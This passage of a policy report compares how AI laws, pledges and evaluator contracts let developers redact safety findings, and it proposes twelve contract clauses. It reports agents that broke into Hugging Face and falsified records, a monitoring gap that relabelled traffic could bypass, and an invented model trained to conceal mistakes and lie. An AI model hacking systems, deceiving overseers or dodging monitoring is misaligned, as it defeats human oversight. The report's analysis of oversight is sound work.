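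Summaries are less satisfactory when the experts disagree. The METR team was not unanimous about Anthropic's speed-up, and changing one assumption in its analysis of benchmark scores moved the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. A second team could read the same evidence in confidence and publish its own estimate. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know that the answer depended heavily on judgement. The company could also release the evidence later, once it had adopted newer methods, though that would be too late to influence decisions about the models evaluated.

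The November assessment did not fully test Anthropic's new terms. According to METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment, whereas the terms announced in October allow it to remove only narrow categories. The assessment began in August, which may explain the difference. If those categories include computing power and training methods, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, the company could still remove much of the same evidence under the new terms.

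## What AI laws and pledges let developers withhold

METR's terms with Anthropic protect METR only as long as Anthropic chooses to offer them. A law could give every evaluator the same rights and specify which parts of a report a developer may redact from the public version. The laws passed so far deal mostly with redactions.

To compare the laws and pledges, suppose an evaluator finds that a model's filter against questions about biological weapons fails when the user writes in a rare language. The public can safely be told that the filter failed, but naming the language would help an attacker, so the name should stay secret until the developer repairs the filter.

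### California and New York leave the full text with the developer

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

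A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the example, the developer could black out the language's name but would have to tell readers that, to protect public safety, it had removed a detail about a safeguard.

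California's SB 53 entitles readers to an explanation of redactions, which readers of online platforms' reports in the EU have no right to. But the developer writes the explanation, and no evaluator has to say whether the missing passage mattered. The developer also doesn't have to give any state office the full text. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would need to obtain the original to prove that a redaction was unnecessary. The developer never has to release the original and may destroy it after five years.

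A developer may not need to redact anything, because SB 53 requires only summaries, which can omit a failed test. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summaries are now confidential and, like reports of safety incidents, exempt from the state's public records law.

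The legislature also dropped a plan for annual outside audits. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can't rely on those protections.

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes a version that required annual independent audits and required developers to make unredacted safety plans available to two state authorities. The final act omits the audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's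 *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) also omits the duty to make unredacted plans available, and it copies California's redaction rule almost word for word.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules requiring developers to submit further reports, including their frameworks. It could probably use that power to ask for the full frameworks.

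### Why SB 53 probably did not cover the OpenAI break-in

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the attack seems to have fallen outside the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
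- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

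No known account of the attack describes deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, which rules out the first three. The fourth arguably applies because agents falsified records, but OpenAI could reasonably say that the cases METR found did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it files nothing if it decides that an event doesn't qualify.

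This is a gap in the law's scope rather than a secrecy exemption, which keeps an existing report from some readers. Here the law may not have required a report at all, so opening the state's files would not help. California would need to widen the definition, for instance to cover a loss of control that injures nobody. SB 53 requires a state department to review some of the law's definitions every year, but not this one.

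Even if OpenAI filed a report, the public could not read it. From 2027, California will publish only anonymised, combined information about the incidents it reviews. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's report, which depended on OpenAI's consent.

### Europe gives the full text to the regulator

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does more to separate what the regulator sees from what the public sees. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information they obtain. This duty limits what they may release, but doesn't entitle a developer to keep anything from the regulator. They may request only what they strictly need. The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code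 if necessary. The experts must protect the same confidential information.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. For models that pose the most serious risks, a signatory must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The signatory may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

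The public gets summaries only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the code does not require it to mark or explain the omissions. In the example, the AI Office should learn that the filter failed, but a reader of the summary might not. The Commission may also refuse a request for the full report. It refused to release X's risk report even though the Digital Services Act required X to publish one, and nothing requires an AI developer to publish its full report.

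The code does more for outside evaluators than the American state laws. A signatory must have independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The signatory must pass any reports from the evaluators to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and must let the evaluators control publication of their findings.

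After release, a signatory must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. It must not punish them for publishing if they follow its disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases such as when publishing the findings would increase a serious risk. The time limit appears in the rules for monitoring released models, so it may not help an evaluator who signs a restrictive contract before release.

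### A federal bill with a right of access

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further on access. Its sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

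The bill would require developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years to have an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer could require the auditor to read these documents on site, and could restrict copying and note-taking. The bill does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, and limits on note-taking hampered the reviewers of Ohio's voting machines.

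The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike the annual audit, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules on the verifier, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it could see.

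At least every six months, the verifier would send its full report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the department's copy. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, describing each removal and the reason for it. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have to review it within 30 days and could read the missing text. Only officials could ask for this review, and the bill doesn't say that the department must order the text restored. But a developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

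Two parts of the bill need repair. One is a ground for redaction that the bill adds to those in the state laws, which would let developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A filter is one of those mechanisms, so if a filter failed in a particular language, its developer could try to redact the whole finding, even though only the language's name is dangerous to publish. Congress could limit this ground to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

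The bill also contradicts itself about the annual audit. One clause gives the department only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the department the unredacted version. If the first clause prevailed, the department would know no more than the public about what the auditor found.

The bill would override state laws on the same subjects. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. Californians would lose their state's rules, but the bill would require audits that their legislature dropped.

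### The White House accord: auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

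On 3 December, the White House announced that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Because the hiring deadline comes first, companies may choose their auditors before the standards are written. If the companies write those standards themselves, the auditors could end up confirming that a company meets its own criteria, as PwC did at Facebook.

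The commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe don't specify what an auditor may see or publish. A developer could satisfy them with terms like those METR has with Anthropic, or with a contract that requires the developer's approval for everything the auditor publishes.

Firms that sell audits have complained about the lack of rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited assessments of AI companies. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai writes that auditors can't simply declare themselves independent, and objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could judge controls it had helped to design. According to the summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, a credible market protects careful auditors from being "undercut by those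 who don't" do the work properly.

Both firms could gain from stricter rules, because compulsory accreditation would bring business to firms that already have it. It might also exclude non-profit evaluators with more experience of frontier models. The criticism about independence is still sound, but a regulator could address it by banning conflicts of interest and requiring relevant expertise, without making every evaluator pay for accreditation.

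### The terms compared

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may the developer keep from the public? | Parts of its framework and model reports, and all internal-use assessments | The full framework and model reports, apart from any necessary summary | Parts of its own reports and of outside audits | The whole audit |
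| On what grounds? | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Sensitive commercial information, effective safeguards | The state grounds, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" and, in verifiers' reports, privacy | None needed |
| Who checks the claim? | The attorney general, through a lawsuit | The AI Office can compare versions, but no set review | The Commerce Department, if an official disputes a redaction in a verifier's report | Nobody |
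| Who holds the full version? | The developer | The developer and the AI Office | The developer and the Commerce Department, though the bill is unclear about annual audits | The developer, including its board committee |
| Must it explain removals publicly? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No | Yes | No |
| When does the secrecy end? | No date | No date | No date, except for reports on models first released in confidence | No date |
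| What may outsiders see? | No right of access | Testing access, and more for the Commission's experts | Whatever an auditor or verifier reasonably needs | Not specified |
| May they publish? | No right to publish | Yes for some evaluators, usually within 30 working days | No right to publish | Not specified |

In the example, none of these terms would require the developer to name the language after repairing the filter. Leaving out the name would do little harm if readers knew that the filter had failed and that the developer had fixed it, but it would do more harm if the name were the only evidence that the developer had tested too few languages.

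### How far can American law force disclosure?

The First Amendment limits compelled speech, but under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the government may require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement reasonably serves its purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Trade secrets can also be property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, so the government might have to compensate companies if it discloses secrets it promised to protect. Legislators therefore have a reason to require disclosure before AI developers submit many reports under the present promises of secrecy.

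## Drafting and checking the terms of an AI evaluation

Because the laws leave so much open, most of an evaluator's rights still come from its contract with the developer. Developers usually write a new contract for each project, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. Some common terms are starting to appear. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which members such as SecureBio have adopted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms for evaluators who work inside a company, but leaves template contracts to later work.

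The table lists twelve clauses in the order a drafter might write them. Someone judging a finished agreement can use the table as a checklist and see which version each of the agreement's clauses is closer to.

| Clause | Permissive version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidential information | Anything non-public that the company marks | Listed categories, each tied to a particular harm |
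| 2. What nobody may withhold | Nothing listed | Scope, access, unfavourable results and serious dangers |
| 3. Access and questions | What the company supplies, on questions it accepts | What the company's own risk staff can see, with reasons for any refusal |
| 4. The evaluator's tests | Shared with the company | Secret from the company, which may not train on them |
| 5. Company review | 30 days, which the company can extend | 15 days, after which silence counts as consent |
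| 6. Burden of proof | The evaluator must justify publishing | The company must justify each removal |
| 7. Disputes | The company decides | An outside referee decides |
| 8. Redaction statement | None | The evaluator says whether removals mattered and were justified |
| 9. Full report | The company only | The company and the regulator, on the same day |
| 10. Expiry | No date | A date for each removal, except personal and customer details |
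| 11. Retaliation | The company can end access at any time | No loss of access or funds over a finding, and no lawsuit over agreed work |
| 12. The agreement itself | Confidential | Published |

### What counts as secret

A broad definition of confidential information is quick to write and protects secrets that nobody thought to list. But it covers bad test results as well as training methods, as the *Argus Leader* test can. A closed list makes the company name its secrets before it sees the findings, as Anthropic did in its October terms with METR. The terms can also require the company to weigh its interests against the public's. Anthropic (2025) removed commercial details from a pilot risk report only where it thought no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests withholding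 details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the evaluation.

Clause 2 should require disclosure of some matters without exception, as the US Clean Air Act does for emission data, because a company under pressure will stretch any definition. But an absolute rule could force out a detail that helps an attacker, so the clause should guarantee that readers learn of a finding and how serious it is, but not every detail. Companies should find it hard to object to disclosing the scope. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already says that assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its tools, the testing methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

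### Access and secret tests

**Clause 3.** A fixed list of materials and questions, like the seven questions in METR's investigation at OpenAI, lets a company plan its costs and security, but it works badly when the evaluator finds something unexpected. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and granting further requests unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

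A METR evaluator who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 found that the company's monitoring covered only agent traffic labelled as coming from its programming tool, Claude Code. The evaluator could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing one setting to relabel the traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

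If the company insists on a list, the drafter could start with the one METR proposed for serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that this list includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

**Clause 4.** A company that sees the tests can point out mistakes in them, but it can also prepare for them, as KPMG did with a stolen list of upcoming inspections. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. Much higher scores on the rest suggest that the model has seen those tasks. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train for particular tasks.

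According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST (2026) is using hidden data to test models that developers volunteer for a new programme, and will publish the results. Once evaluators stop using a test, they should release it so that others can check their work, unless the test itself is dangerous.

### Reviewing the draft

**Clause 5.** Company review catches factual errors and real secrets, but an open-ended review can delay a report until it is no longer useful. A contract between a company and a university, reproduced in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), gives the company 30 days to require the deletion of confidential information. The company can delay publication for up to 30 more days to apply for patents. It must also let the researcher disclose enough about the data to give a complete and accurate account of the results. This last term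 is worth copying because it stops a company from deleting so much that the study no longer makes sense.

The company's review of the report should cover only errors and confidential information. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face investigation went beyond these, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. Those changes may have improved the report, but readers can't judge whether they did. A company that dislikes a report's emphasis can publish a reply.

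**Clause 6.** The company should explain what harm it expects from publishing each passage it wants withheld, as European drug companies must, because it knows what that harm is. Making the evaluator justify publication instead would protect a company that can't explain a secret without revealing more of it, but the evaluator may be unable to show the public benefit without the evidence it wants to publish. The Danish researchers had the same problem with drug trial reports.

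METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report provides four questions for testing the company's explanation:

- What kind of material did the company remove?
- Does its stated reason fit?
- Does its interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Does the removal affect any disagreement with the company's conclusions?

METR broadly accepted Anthropic's five redactions, but found that one labelled as intellectual property instead contained other commercially sensitive information. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one removed passage with little downside.

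**Clause 7.** Letting the company settle disputes is quick and limits how many people see its secrets. If the evaluator settles them, a mistake could permanently expose a secret. A referee costs money and is one more person who sees the secrets, but has no stake in the result. The European Ombudsman's staff played a similar role in the dispute over drug trial files. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, which could also appoint referees. Until that body exists, the contract could name a retired judge and a technical adviser whom both sides accept.

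**Clause 8.** The evaluator should write the statement about redactions, whereas Facebook wrote its own. Some companies may accept a statement on whether the redactions mattered but resist one on whether they were justified. METR's October terms with Anthropic allow both.

### Copies, deadlines and protection

**Clause 9.** The company and the regulator should get the full report at the same time, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers. A regulator that sees only the public version can't check what the company removed. If no regulator will take a copy, the company's board should get one, though a board is a weaker check. Each extra copy can still leak or end up in court. Charnock and colleagues mention a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

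**Clause 10.** Permanent redaction saves the work of reviewing old redactions and is appropriate for a customer's name, but not for an unrepaired flaw or a training method that rivals will soon surpass. The 12-month limit used by American accounting inspectors gives firms a reason to fix flaws, which a redaction with no end date would not.

**Clause 11.** A company needs to be able to cut off an evaluator that leaks or has been hacked, but it could also use that power to punish criticism. A reader commenting on METR's OpenAI report pointed out that OpenAI could limit future access, stop providing free credits or not invite outsiders next time. No clause can make a company renew a contract, but this one can require written reasons for ending access and let the referee review them. It should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within the agreed limits, since Sequoia stopped a county's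 voting machine examination with a legal threat. Charnock and colleagues would also preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

**Clause 12.** Companies can redact prices and security arrangements from a published agreement, but the rest should be public, unlike the secret agreement that Roche proposed over Tamiflu. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects, but had to judge independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed. NIST has published the terms for one of its AI evaluations in its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, so publication is possible.

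### An invented case: 60 findings and nine requests

In this invented case, an evaluator working inside an AI company makes 60 findings, and the company asks to remove nine. One of the nine is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The evaluator found that, to save money, the company had an older model grade the new model's answers during training. The older model gave high marks to answers that concealed mistakes, so the new model learned to conceal its mistakes.

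| Requested removal | Permissive terms | Strict terms |
|---|---|---|
| Two training details: the number of practice problems and the method of writing them | Removed | Removed for two years, because neither affects a conclusion |
| Two unrepaired security flaws | Removed | Summary published, technical details delayed |
| One repaired security flaw | Removed | Published |
| The name of a hospital that complained about the model | Removed | Name removed permanently, complaint published |
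| Two unflattering results: the model lied in 12 of 100 tests, and staff skipped a safety review | Removed | Published |
| The grading method that taught the model to conceal mistakes | Removed | Danger published, grader's design removed for two years |

Under the permissive terms, the public reads 51 findings and has no sign that any are missing. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model is honest and that the staff follow the rules. A redaction statement would correct that impression.

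Under the strict terms, the public gets 54 findings in full, four in part, and a description of the two that are missing. The evaluator also says that the missing training details don't affect its conclusions, but says the grader's design would help readers judge the danger.

The hardest decision is how much to reveal about the grading method. The company could argue that even mentioning a grader gives rivals a useful hint. The referee could let the report say only that training rewarded the model for concealing mistakes, and how often it now conceals them. Readers would learn of the danger, and the regulator would have the full explanation. But other developers may be using the same method, and so vague a warning would not tell them enough to fix it. If the regulator found that they were using it, that would be a strong reason to end the secrecy early.

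The strict timetable would run as follows:

- **Day 0:** The evaluator sends the full draft to the company and the regulator.
- **Day 15:** The company returns its factual corrections and nine requests, with a reason for each.
- **Day 20:** The evaluator accepts five requests, including delays for the details of the two unrepaired flaws, and rejects four.
- **Day 25:** The company appeals against one rejection, on the grading method.
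- **Day 35:** The referee rules.
- **Day 40:** The evaluator publishes the report. If the referee is late, it publishes with the disputed passage blacked out.
- **Day 90:** The details of the two flaws follow, unless the referee has allowed more time for repairs.
- **Day 770:** The two-year removals end, unless the company shows that the information is still secret and valuable.

Under the permissive terms, the company extends its 30-day review twice, and the shortened report appears on day 90. The strict terms take 40 days, close to the 30 working days that the EU's code usually allows a developer to delay publication. Even 40 days is too long if people are in immediate danger, so the evaluator should be free to issue a short public warning at once.

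### Warning signs from outside

Most readers will never see the full report, and many won't see the agreement. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports leave out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and the access they received. An omission may therefore be carelessness, but these signs are good reasons to ask questions:

- The report gives a favourable opinion without stating its scope, the model version or the access behind it.
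- Passages are missing without reasons, or the evaluator had deep access to secrets and the report doesn't mention redactions at all.
- Only the company vouches that the removals were unimportant.
- The company quotes an evaluation that the evaluator has not published. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.
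- The report appears long after the work ended, or after the decision it was supposed to inform.
- A model's scores jump on tests the company has seen but not on new ones.
- The company replaces an evaluator soon after a critical report.

### Objections to the strict terms

**Companies may refuse access.** Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments expose willing companies to embarrassment and lawsuits, while those that refuse avoid both. They discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might attract nervous companies, but they would be most likely to use it when the findings were worst. Charnock and colleagues instead favour a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

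The closed list of secrets, the company review and the referee address a company's fear of losing secrets but do little about its fear of embarrassment. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access despite the critical review in May, but Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation, and other companies may react differently.

A drafter who has to compromise could allow a longer review or later expiry dates for training details. Giving up clause 2, the redaction statement or the publication of the agreement would be worse, because readers could not tell how much to trust the report. If a company still refuses, only outside pressure will help. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI.

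**Staff may write less down.** Clause 3 partly answers this objection, because evaluators can test the systems themselves and interview people. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. The regulator's copy could make them even more cautious. A drafter can add a promise not to name staff who speak to the evaluator, as NASA does for pilots. The contract can also list records the company must keep, such as test logs and release decisions, and let the evaluator report any that are missing. Even then, managers could still raise concerns by phone instead of in writing.

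**Companies may choose lenient evaluators.** If every evaluator works on the same published terms, a company can't choose one for its weaker contract, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want standard terms. But none of the twelve clauses stops it from choosing one known for gentle conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest and making evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed. Long waits could make recruitment harder, though, because few people have the necessary expertise.

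Separating the evaluator's pay from the company would help more. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a company that picks its own evaluator could still pick a lenient one, so someone independent of the developers would need to assign evaluators.
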